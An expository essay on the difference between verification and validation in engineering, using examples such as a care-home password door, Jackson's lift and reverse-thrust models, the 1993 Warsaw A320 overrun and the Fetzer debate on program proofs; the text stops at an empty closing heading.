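# Validation versus verification: why a system can meet its specification and still fail its purpose

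## What verification and validation mean

Verification and validation, usually shortened to V&V, are two checks that engineers make on a system before they rely on it. Verification compares the system with a written description of what it must do. Validation checks whether a system that fits the description will do what people want from it where they will use it, so a system can pass verification and still fail validation. Engineers use both checks on spacecraft, medical devices and ordinary business software.

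Steve Easterbrook, a software engineering researcher, gives a small example in a draft textbook chapter, *What are requirements?* (2004). The owners of a building want only authorised people to get in. The computer that controls the door cannot detect whether someone is authorised, only what they type, so the designers specify that it should unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. A programmer writes code that does exactly this. The system works in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private. In a care home for the elderly, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, a valid password no longer shows who is at the door.

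The care home's door software has no bug, so a tester who compared the door with the rule would find nothing wrong. The mistake was in an unstated assumption behind the rule, that residents would keep their passwords to themselves.

### Boehm's two questions

The software engineer Barry Boehm stated the distinction in the form most engineers know, first in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). Verification means checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation means checking whether the team is building the right product.

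The two comparisons differ more than the play on word order suggests. An engineer can check whether the door software is right using the software and the rule, both of which can be readily available. Checking whether it is the right software requires knowing about the building, the people in it and what worries the owners, and much of that may not be written down. A National Academies report on software assurance traces "verification" to the Latin *veritas* (truth) and "validation" to *valere* (to be worth), which fits this contrast.

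Easterbrook also concludes that, given a precise enough specification and full knowledge of the program and the computer that runs it, the outcome of verification does not depend on the opinions of whoever carries it out, and a machine could conceivably do the work. Easterbrook considers validation always subjective, because two people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the real requirements are. "Subjective" seems too strong for part of this. Whether care-home residents share passwords is a matter of fact that a few days of watching the door would probably settle. Judgement is needed to decide which facts to check and to weigh, for example, the risk of strangers getting in against the risk of residents being stuck outside.

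### Specification, implementation, testing and proof

A specification describes what a machine must do at its inputs and outputs, where it interacts with the world. An implementation is the program or device built to satisfy it. Engineers compare the two mainly by testing, which means running the implementation and looking at the results, or by formal proof, which means reasoning about it mathematically.

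*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the two methods can differ. Suppose the specification is to compute the factorial *n*! of any whole number *n* from 0 upwards, where 0! is 1 and *n*! is otherwise the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The implementation returns 1 if *n* is 0, and otherwise returns *n* times the result for *n* − 1. The paper includes this program in Haskell and OCaml, with almost identical text. For *n* = 30, the Haskell version correctly returns 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000, but the OCaml version returns 458,793,068,007,522,304, which is far too small.

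The reason is that OCaml stores ordinary whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too large wraps round to a wrong value. On a modern machine, 20! is the largest factorial that fits. A tester who tried every input from 0 to 20 would see only correct answers and might well stop there.

The computing pioneer Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in Rome in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, quotes the remark in *Verification and Validation (V&V)* and explains that a tester sees a program fail only after supplying an input on which it fails, and that practical test suites cannot cover every such input.

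A proof covers all the inputs at once. For 0 the program returns 1, which is 0!. If it returns the right answer, (*n* − 1)!, for *n* − 1, then for *n* it returns *n* × (*n* − 1)!, which is *n*!. So it is right for 1, hence for 2, and so on. The argument holds only if multiplication in the programming language matches mathematical multiplication, which it does in the Haskell version, memory permitting, but not in the OCaml version. A proof that started from an exact mathematical account of OCaml would fail at 21 and expose the error before anybody had run the program, which is the great attraction of formal proof. But neither the proof nor the tests show whether the customer needed factorials.

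### The definitions in the standards

Contracts and safety regulations need firmer definitions than Boehm's informal questions. Much of the official wording comes from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) repeats the 2015 definitions, with its own notes, in its online dictionary under *verification* (2024) and *validation* (2024). The fifth edition of the ISO text, *Quality management* (2026), has since replaced the 2015 edition and changed some definitions. In the 2015 wording, verification uses objective evidence to confirm that a thing meets "specified requirements", and validation uses it to confirm that the thing meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application".

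Whether the care-home door passes validation depends on what "requirements" means. The door fails if the requirements are whatever the use in fact demands, but it may pass if they are what somebody wrote down for that use. The IEC's note to its entry supports the first, wider reading, since it describes validation as gaining confidence that a system can achieve its goals in its operational environment.

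NASA's guidance for systems engineers, *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, is more explicit. Verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, with typical users and under realistic or simulated conditions. This is close to Boehm's distinction, but NASA ties validation to a document too, the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes how people will use the system. If the ConOps for the door assumed that residents keep secrets, a validation that only checked the door against the ConOps would miss the problem.

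The current edition of IEEE 1012, the V&V standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, dates from 2024. According to the summary that IEEE (2025) published with it, V&V processes determine whether the output of each development activity meets its requirements and whether the finished product suits its intended use and its users' needs, which is the same pair that Boehm distinguished. In an older edition, *Software Verification and Validation* (2004), the two overlap. Validation there gives evidence that software solves the right problem, for instance that it models physical laws correctly and uses the proper assumptions about the system, but also that it satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, which is a comparison with a document. The definition of *Validation* that the US Department of Energy (DOE) takes from the same edition goes further by making the two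 senses alternatives. Validation may determine whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", or it may provide evidence that the software solves the right problem and meets user needs. Under that wording, an engineer could check only the specified requirements and truthfully report having validated the system.

### IEC 61508 and the missing word

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, resolves the ambiguity by treating validation as a check against a specification, the reading that Boehm's distinction was supposed to rule out. Its 2010 edition starts from nearly the same ISO definition that others use, which refers to a specific intended use. A note, which Ladkin reproduces in full, then defines validation as demonstrating that the system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects, and software validation as confirming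 that "the software satisfies the software safety requirements specification".

By Boehm's test, what IEC 61508 calls validation is verification, because it compares a product with a document and takes the document as given. The standard uses "verification" for a separate activity that differs in scope. It checks that the output of each development phase meets the objectives and requirements set for that phase, whereas validation checks the whole software or system against the safety requirements specification. The care-home door could pass both if its specification contained the password rule and nothing about sharing.

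Ladkin objects that this vocabulary gives engineers no way to name the door's failure. The argument depends on the same ambiguity in "requirements". If the word means the actual need, then when a system goes wrong in a situation nobody foresaw, engineers have to say, oddly, that it fulfilled its requirements specification but did not meet its requirements. If the word means the requirements specification, engineers have no term for software that fulfils its specification but acts wrongly in circumstances the specification leaves out.

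One solution Ladkin considers is to treat the unforeseen situation as another "specific intended use" for which the system turns out not to be valid. But the phrase doesn't fit, because nobody intends a use that nobody has thought of. Ladkin suggests that the official definitions make better sense for a part that one company sells and another builds into its own system. The seller verifies that the part performs its general task, and the buyer validates that it performs that task under the conditions of the buyer's system. This distinction is useful, but in both cases the task is already specified in writing.

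An activity without a name is hard to plan or budget for, even if some competent engineers will surely look for gaps in a specification whatever the standard calls the search. There is some evidence that blurring the two terms affects how people work. In *Validation*, a presentation to systems engineers, Armstrong (2011) reports hearing in appraisals of companies: "We don't do validation, the customer does". When Armstrong asked students to name validation risks and early ways to reduce them, they mostly named technical risks of missing the specification, and proposed extra testing and design margin. Few proposed visiting the site or putting a prototype in front of users. Armstrong gives no counts, so these observations show that the confusion exists among practising engineers and students, but not how common it is.

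### Validating requirements and validating the finished system

Part of the confusion arises because engineers validate two different things. They can ask whether the written requirements are the right ones, long before anything exists to test, and whether the finished system serves its users. Official guidance does not always cover both. Armstrong notes that a 2006 manual of the US Federal Aviation Administration limits validation to assuring that requirements are correct and complete, while a guide from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the word to a product's conformity with client requirements.

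Armstrong reproduces a two-by-two table by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek that keeps the activities apart. Applied to the door, it comes out roughly like this:

| | The written requirements | The finished door |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Are they clear, consistent and possible to check? | Does the lock open for every valid password and for nothing else? |
| **Validation** | Do they capture what the owners need in this building? | With residents using it, do only authorised people get in? |

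The cells in the left-hand column are the easiest to mix up. Armstrong describes a supposed validation of a requirement that set a maximum delivery time for messages. People discussed whether it might conflict with a data reliability requirement that allowed the system to lose some data, since a lost message never arrives. That was a sensible check, but it compared one requirement with another, and nobody considered whether the delivery time mattered to operations. Carson (2018), writing at Boeing, guards against this mistake by defining a validated requirement as one that satisfies stakeholder needs.

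Timing does not separate verification from validation either. NASA recommends validating in every phase of development, using models where no product exists yet. It recommends this most of all in the earliest phases, when changing direction still costs little.

Whether a test counts as verification or validation depends on what the tester compares the result with. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as methods for both. Someone who types valid and invalid passwords into a door lock and compares its responses with the specified rule is verifying the lock. Validation could mean watching the door for a week to see who comes through. So the clause in IEC 61508 that makes testing the main validation method for software does not by itself bring the check closer to users' needs. Ladkin also objects to the clause because software that runs continuously, such as feedback control,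 would need an impractical number of tests to support the standard's higher reliability levels.

### The usage from here on

Writers still disagree about what "verification" and "validation" mean. Bernardi and colleagues define formal verification as software validation by formal methods. That definition is harmless in a chapter about proving programs correct, but it would be unworkable in any discussion of whether a proved program is the right one. It is therefore worth giving the two terms fixed definitions.

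The *purpose* of a system is what the people concerned want it to bring about in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *requirement* is a written condition on the world that the system must make true, such as "only authorised people enter". An *environment assumption* is a statement about the world that the designers take to be true whatever the machine does, such as "residents keep their passwords private". *Specification* and *implementation* are defined above, and *conformity* means that an implementation satisfies its specification.

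*Verification* means checking one description or artefact against another that the checker takes as given, especially an implementation against its specification. *Validation* means gathering evidence that the requirements, the environment assumptions and the specification fit the purpose and the real world. A trial of the finished system can supply such evidence. For example, if a building's door conforms to its specification and strangers still get in, the fault must lie in the specification or in what its writers believed about the building.

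On this usage, what IEC 61508 calls software validation is verification. There is still no single word for Ladkin's nameless case, but it can be described: the care-home door is a conforming implementation of an invalid specification.

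## How a specification is connected to a purpose

The care home's owners were concerned about strangers, but the specification of their door was about passwords. Only a belief about the residents connected the two. *The meaning of requirements*, by the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), gives a general way to write down such beliefs so that people can check them. Much of this method grew out of his work with Pamela Zave, who recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled some basic issues, including what requirements mean. They concluded that requirements are only about the machine's surroundings.

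### The machine and its environment

In Jackson's terms, the *machine* is what developers build, usually a general-purpose computer running their software. The *environment* is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. For software that controls a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The boundary between machine and environment depends on the job, so for a programmer writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment.

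A machine can affect its environment only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls *shared phenomena*. In the lift, the machine controls some of these, such as switching on the motor. The environment controls others, such as the change to a bit in the machine's memory when a sensor detects the car at floor 2. Events and states that belong to only one side are *private*. A passenger getting tired of waiting and walking off is private to the environment, and the position of the computer's disk heads is private to the machine.

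Most of what customers want is private to the environment, meaning that the machine has no direct access to it. For example, people who press a lift button want the car to come, but the machine can't directly access the car's position. Jackson considers this typical, because customers usually care about effects some distance from the machine in the chain of cause and effect.

A specification can refer only to shared phenomena, because a programmer should be able to build the machine from it without knowing anything more about lifts or care homes. "Unlock the door for authorised people" does not qualify, since a program cannot act on a fact that never reaches its inputs. Jackson accepts two basic forms of statement. One requires the machine to cause an event within a certain time whenever a condition holds, and the other forbids an event whenever a condition holds. The condition must depend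 only on the history of shared phenomena, and the machine must control the event. "When someone enters a valid password, unlock the door within one second" is an acceptable statement of the first form.

### How the lift reaches the floor

If the requirement (R) concerns things the machine cannot interact with directly, and the specification (S) covers only things it can, then facts about the environment are needed to connect S to R. These are the environment assumptions (E). Jackson distinguishes R from E with two terms from grammar. R is in the optative mood, which expresses a wish, and E is in the indicative, which states how things are. "Assumption" is a safer term for E than Jackson's description, "what we know to be true", because designers can be wrong about the environment.

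Suppose R says that a car called from below must stop at the floor where the passenger is waiting. Jackson gives these properties of the lift:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the machine switches the motor off while the car is rising, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

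The specification then says that the software only has to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the passenger's floor to come on, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches. The car therefore reaches the passenger, stopping a quarter of an inch below the floor, although the software never measures its position.

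If wear lets the car coast for 10 inches, the software switches the motor off at the same point as before, and the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor, where somebody may trip. The machine still satisfies S, but R is false because one statement in E has become false.

Jackson writes the relationship between the three descriptions like this:

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S. So if a machine that satisfies S operates in an environment with the properties in E, the environment will also have the property in R.

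Jackson insists that E and S must entail R. This is stronger than requiring the statement "if E and S, then R" to be true, because that statement could itself be a further claim about the environment. In the door example, if the residents keep their passwords private and the lock follows its rule, it may be true that only authorised people get in. But it does not follow, because a resident might hold the door open for a stranger. If nobody in the building ever does that, the designers have to say so in E, where somebody can question it.

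Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds that the statements must be consistent with one another. In standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a proof of R from contradictory assumptions does not show that R holds.

E is easy to get wrong, partly because it has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and machines change people's habits. Nobody could have observed the residents sharing passwords before the home had a password lock. The statements in E also vary widely in reliability. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold because of natural laws from hypotheses, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°", and from expectations about what people will do. The lift car will stay in its shaft, but residents may need training or house rules to keep a password secret.

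Sometimes no specification can satisfy the customer's requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No machine attached to ordinary lift equipment can do this, because it cannot sense who pressed which button or who got out. The customer would have to change the environment. Easterbrook describes a milder case in which engineers add sensors that detect whether anyone is waiting at a floor. This turns a private phenomenon into a shared one, although the sensors' cost and poor accuracy may outweigh the benefit.

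### Parnas's four variables

The software engineer David Parnas developed a similar scheme for control systems, the four-variable model. It treats the sensors and actuators separately from the software. *Monitored variables* are quantities in the world that the system has to track, such as an aircraft's altitude, and *controlled variables* are those it changes, such as the angle of the wing flaps. The software has access to neither. It receives *inputs* from sensors and sends *outputs* to actuators. Five relations connect the variables:

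| Relation | What it describes | Counterpart in Jackson's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| REQ | How controlled variables should depend on monitored ones | R |
| NAT | How nature links the two anyway | E |
| IN | How sensors turn monitored variables into inputs | E |
| SOFT | How the software turns inputs into outputs | S |
| OUT | How actuators turn outputs into changes in controlled variables | E |

IN and OUT fall under E because, as van Lamsweerde notes, the machine in this model is the software alone. The software's behaviour, the devices and nature must together satisfy REQ, as in the entailment. The extra detail helps diagnose failures. For instance, a jammed floor sensor makes IN false, while a car that coasts too far makes NAT false, and the two need different repairs.

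### Four questions instead of one

With R, E and S written down, "will this system serve its purpose?" becomes four questions:

1. Does the implementation satisfy S? (verification)
2. Do E and S entail R? (verification)
3. Is E true? (validation)
4. Does R express the purpose? (validation)

Easterbrook divides them between verification and validation in the same way, and thinks a machine could in principle answer the second as well as the first. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), describes the two pairs as proving things about a model, which is mathematics, and proving that the model is correct, which is empirical.

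Easterbrook observes that engineers usually check the second question by hand, if they check it at all, because precise versions of R and E are hard to write. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a level crossing. R requires the gate to be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and S requires the machine to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. S alone does not guarantee R, but R follows if E includes the assumptions that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A train at 30 metres per second would arrive in under seven seconds, while the gate was still moving.

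When the deduction fails, the slides offer three remedies: strengthen S, strengthen E or weaken R. Strengthening E is tempting because it can take a single sentence, such as the one about train speeds. That sentence completes the proof whether or not drivers keep to the limit, so it only moves the problem from the second question to the third, and somebody still has to find out how fast the trains go.

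The fourth question can reveal a mistake even when the first three have good answers. Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake for cars, where R requires the brake to come off when the engine speeds up. Suppose the sensors work, S entails R and the software satisfies S. The brake then comes off whenever the engine speeds up. However, the purpose is to release the brake when the driver wants to start, and the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on. On a hot day, the brake could release when nobody intends to drive away.

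The engineers could instead have written the driver's intention into R. They would then have had to assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, and the same mistake would have counted as a false E. So the boundary between the third and fourth questions depends partly on how much the engineers write down as requirements.

Easterbrook words the last two questions more strictly, asking whether the analysts have discovered and understood *all* the relevant facts and requirements. Knowing all the facts is not logically necessary, because if everything in E is true and R follows from E and S, other facts cannot invalidate the conclusion. A missing requirement can matter, however, because a system can meet every listed requirement and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out.

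*The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, a later paper on the Jackson and Zave approach, objects that their reference model does not explain how to use its distinctions to help assure that a system is valid. This seems fair, since the four questions help engineers locate a mistake but give them no way to discover that trains go faster than the designers believed.

### Reverse thrust and wheel pulses

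The best-known example of a false E concerns aircraft. After landing, a jet can direct its engines' thrust forwards to slow itself down. Doing this in the air is extremely dangerous, so designers want the control software to prevent it. Easterbrook works through the case, which comes from Jackson, in roughly these terms:

- **R:** reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
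- **S:** reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- **E1:** the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **E2:** the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software cannot sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so S refers to wheel pulses instead. R follows from S by two substitutions. E1 lets us replace "the sensors are sending pulses" in S with "the wheels are turning", and E2 lets us replace that with "the aircraft is moving on the runway". The proof is sound, and a tester who fed pulses to the software and watched the output would find that it satisfied S.

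E2 can fail in two ways. If the wheels turn in the air, reverse thrust becomes available in flight, which R was written to prevent. Easterbrook's example, not a very serious one, is mice stowing away in the wheel compartment and exercising on the wheels. If the wheels don't turn on the runway, the pilots can't use reverse thrust when they need it. This can happen during aquaplaning, when a layer of water holds the tyres off the surface and they slide without turning.

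Textbooks and lectures often present this example as the explanation of a real crash. In the version that Godfrey and colleagues teach, an airliner's wheels aquaplaned on a wet runway, so there were no pulses and no reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway. Van Lamsweerde places the crash at Warsaw airport but says only that the false assumption might have caused it. The aircraft at Warsaw did not use the logic in the example.

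### What happened at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

An A320 has three main means of slowing down on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust, and the wheels have brakes. Each had its own condition:

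| System | What had to be true before it would work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Enough weight on both main landing gear legs to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both |
| Thrust reversers | Enough weight on both main legs to compress their shock absorbers |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | A wheel speed at both main legs above 0.8 times a reference speed that the brake computer calculated |

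The condition for the reversers did not depend on wheel speed. The crew also could not override the conditions for the spoilers or reversers.

Expecting a crosswind, the pilot landed with the aircraft banked to the right. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The flight recorder registered the left main gear on the ground nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers would not deploy, and the wheel brakes did not work. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left gear came down, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The wheel brakes started to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down, 13 seconds after the right gear had. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

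Aquaplaning did matter. Höhl and Ladkin's (1997) causal analysis of the accident connects it with the delay in the wheel brakes, and the aircraft's deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres of runway. But aquaplaning does not explain the nine seconds without reversers. The reversers were locked until there was weight on the left leg, and they would have stayed locked even if every wheel had been spinning freely. An engineer who relied on the lecture version and fitted better wheel sensors would not have fixed that problem.

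The important assumption was closer to "when the aircraft has landed, both main legs carry weight", and whether this was false depends on what "landed" means. Jackson recommends a *designation* for every basic term, which is a written rule for recognising when the term applies. Jackson illustrates the danger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and the mistake was easy to make because there was no clear rule for "shut".

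During the nine seconds at Warsaw, the right main gear was on the runway, the nose gear touched down after three seconds, and the wings still carried part of the weight. If that counts as having landed, the assumption E was false. If landing requires weight on both main legs, E was true and the requirement R was wrong, because it kept the pilots from using two means of slowing an aircraft moving at more than 80 metres per second. Either way, finding the mistake was a job for validation. Checking the system against its specification would probably have revealed no fault, since the investigators found the aircraft serviceable and the spoilers and reversers began to work once their conditions were met.

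### The other causes

Many factors besides the braking logic contributed to the accident. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The aircraft first touched the runway at an airspeed of about 152 knots, when the appropriate speed for its weight was about 130. The wind had also shifted, and the tower's wind information was out of date. A tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, raised the aircraft's ground speed to 170 knots. Several millimetres of water probably lay on the runway, and three of the four main tyres were considerably worn.

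Some of these factors also helped make the assumption about the landing gear fail. The extra speed kept the wings generating lift, and the bank put the weight on the right leg. The crew had reasons for both. How the designers expected an aircraft to touch down did not match how pilots might sensibly fly in bad weather.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the nine seconds mattered. Between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots in 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres of runway left at that point. If braking had taken effect at once, the aircraft might just have stayed on the runway.

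The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after receiving the windshear information. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems and that the operations manual contained too little information about longer landing distances.

Höhl and Ladkin argue that these conclusions omit causes that the body of the investigators' report describes. Their method, the Why-Because Graph, counts one event or state as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, other things being as equal as possible. They trace the accident back to 16 starting points, three of which they mark with question marks. The starting points include the braking logic, the earth bank and the runway surface, but the last two appear in neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors. *An Example of Why-Because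 Analysis*, a later treatment of the accident with the same method, explains that the pilot died from striking the inside of the cockpit when the aircraft hit the bank, and that the same collision started the fire whose smoke killed the passenger.

The test treats every necessary condition alike, including the weather front, so it cannot show that the bank mattered more than the crew's decisions. Höhl and Ladkin's stronger complaint is practical: the investigators did not recommend moving the bank because they had not listed it as a cause. Höhl and Ladkin also note that the Polish authorities, who were responsible for the report, controlled the bank and the runway surface, but they draw no conclusion from this.

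They think it is probably wrong to treat the braking logic as the main cause, as many commentators did. They argue that the same landing could have been a mere incident if the area beyond the runway had been clear. Engineers could have fixed the rule about the landing gear, and the next aircraft to overrun for some other reason would still have faced the same bank.

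## Why conformity to a specification does not prove fitness for purpose

No verification result, however thorough, shows by itself that a system is fit for its purpose. The aircraft's braking system at Warsaw and the password lock in the care home probably both did what their designers had specified. These two examples do not establish the general claim, because it might seem that only a more thorough proof was missing.

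### The argument

In this argument, a "world" is a complete way things might be, including how the environment behaves and what the people concerned want.

1. The result of verifying a system depends only on its implementation and its specification.
2. The same implementation and specification can occur in one world where the system serves its purpose and in another where it does not.
3. So the result of verification is the same in both worlds.
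4. A result that is the same in both worlds cannot show which of them is the actual one.
5. So verification alone cannot show that the system serves its purpose.

The first premise follows from what verification is. Someone can check the door program against its rule without knowing who lives in the building.

The second premise needs an example, and the door provides one:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
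|---|---|---|
| **Implementation** | The door program | The same program |
| **Specification** | Unlock for a valid password and for nothing else | The same rule |
| **Result of verification** | The program conforms | The program conforms |
| **Environment** | People keep their passwords private | People share their passwords |
| **Purpose: keep strangers out** | Met | Not met |

Designers need environment assumptions (E) when the requirement (R) does not follow from the specification (S) alone, which means that S could be true while R is false. So whenever E is needed, there is a possible world in which the machine conforms to its specification but the requirement is not met.

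The purpose can vary too. Suppose the residents of two care homes all keep their door passwords private. One home's owners worry about strangers getting in, while the other's worry more about residents who forget the password and get stuck outside in winter. The same lock might suit the first home and be a bad choice for the second.

The argument does not show that the second world is likely. A lift designer can reasonably assume that the car will stay in its shaft, but because of what engineers know about lifts, not because the software has been proved correct. A company's proof that its software is correct may also reasonably raise a customer's confidence in the specification, because companies that go to such trouble tend to be careful. But that is evidence about the company, and a customer could get it from other signs of care.

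### How much a proof adds

Verification still matters. Suppose a specification has a 0.9 probability of being adequate, and the implementation has an independent 0.8 probability of conforming to it. If the system succeeds only when both hold, its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the engineers then correct the program until they have a perfect proof of conformity, the probability of success rises to 0.9, which is the most that verification can achieve with this specification.

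In 100 such projects, on average, 72 would succeed without a proof. Another 18 would have an adequate specification but a faulty program, 8 would have an inadequate specification but a conforming program, and 2 would have both faults. Proofs would prevent the 18 failures caused by faulty programs alone, reducing the total from 28 to 10. The remaining 10 failures would all have inadequate specifications.

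Perfecting the specifications alone would rescue only the 8 and raise the probability of success to 0.80. With these numbers, a proof is therefore the better investment if the two cost the same. If the specification were adequate with probability 0.5, a perfect proof would raise the probability of success only from 0.40 to 0.50.

The numbers are invented, and the model is too simple. Independence is doubtful because a muddled account of the job can spoil both the specification and the program. Without independence, the probability that both are good could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, so the proof would add between 0.10 and 0.20. The model also treats a specification as either adequate or inadequate, whereas most suit some situations and not others, and it ignores that some failures matter far more than others.

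A system can also serve its purpose without meeting its specification. Take a level crossing whose gate needs 10 seconds to lower. Its specification requires the gate to start lowering when a train is 200 metres away, which is too late for trains travelling at 30 metres per second. If a bug made the gate start lowering at 400 metres, it would have more than 13 seconds, so correcting the program to match the specification would make the crossing more dangerous.

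Finally, the model depends on two much-disputed assumptions. The first is that a proof about a program establishes how the physical machine will behave, and the second is that attempting the proof does not change the quality of the specification.

### Smith on the model and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proofs of correctness have fundamental limits. His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

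Nobody had proved the warning system correct, and Smith asks whether a proof would have helped. The designers had not foreseen reflections from the moon, so a formal specification would probably have omitted them too. The program could then have satisfied the specification and still raised the alarm.

Smith explains that designers work from a model, a simplified picture of the relevant part of the world. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by the metal in them, a model that works well enough for cars but often fails for bicycles. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of their model. A proof that the program meets the specification therefore shows only that two descriptions agree, which Smith proposes calling "relative consistency" instead of correctness. It does not show that the model fits the world in which the machine acts.

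This is the two-world argument with the model made explicit. Smith also makes the stronger claim that every model leaves out indefinitely many things, so "there will always be another moon-rise". The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. As Smith acknowledges, a model causes trouble when it leaves out something relevant. The traffic engineers' model also omits taxi drivers' temperaments, and the lights may work well enough anyway. How often omissions matter depends on the system. Smith thinks modelling works best where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and well defined, as in a warehouse inventory.

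### Fetzer on the program and the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer described a different limit in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract procedure, and people can prove things about it as they can about triangles. A program, in Fetzer's sense, makes a physical machine do things. People can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, so no deduction can guarantee it. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility".

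Fetzer was mainly attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But Hoare made an exception for hardware faults. In a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, he expected proofs of the program, compiler and hardware to give a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

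DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued earlier, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that mathematicians trust proofs because other mathematicians read and test them, and that program verification was bound to fail because it lacked this process. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so few people want to read them. Fetzer largely set this argument aside. Better proof-checking software might help with the problem they described, but Fetzer's objection would apply even to a flawless proof.

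The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs and did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised something very close to such guarantees. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from "relative" verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive.

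Other replies addressed the substance, and the logician Jon Barwise summarised several of them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that if engineers describe a computer in enough detail, down to its logic gates, the gap between the description and the device becomes too small to matter. They said that denying any relation between a physical gate and the logical function it computes would mean denying that physics can use mathematics. Barwise agreed that verification is a branch of applied mathematics, and he thought its models of computers were unusually good because people build computers and understand them well. But he thought people in the field sometimes forgot that a model of a computer is not the computer itself.

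Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes Fetzer's claim that nobody can ever verify a running program by logic alone. He considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so that nothing could violate it. A one-step proof then shows that any program running on any machine satisfies it. But this does not refute Fetzer's point for a specification that requires something to happen, such as a door opening.

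Fetzer was right that a proof about a program does not guarantee the behaviour of a physical machine, and most of the critics accepted this. The disagreement was over whether anyone needed to be told. Paulson, who wrote in during the dispute, thinks the argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether (*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, 2025). There may have been a few such people. In a 1989 draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy describes the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on cases.

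McCarthy did not expect certainty, though, and listed ways a verified program could still go wrong. The machine might fail, its manual might describe it wrongly, or the compiler or proof checker might contain a mistake. The specification might also not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy remarked that we would be much better off if machine errors were the usual reason programs fail to meet their specifications. That seems the right way to judge the practical importance of Fetzer's point.

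### Two different gaps

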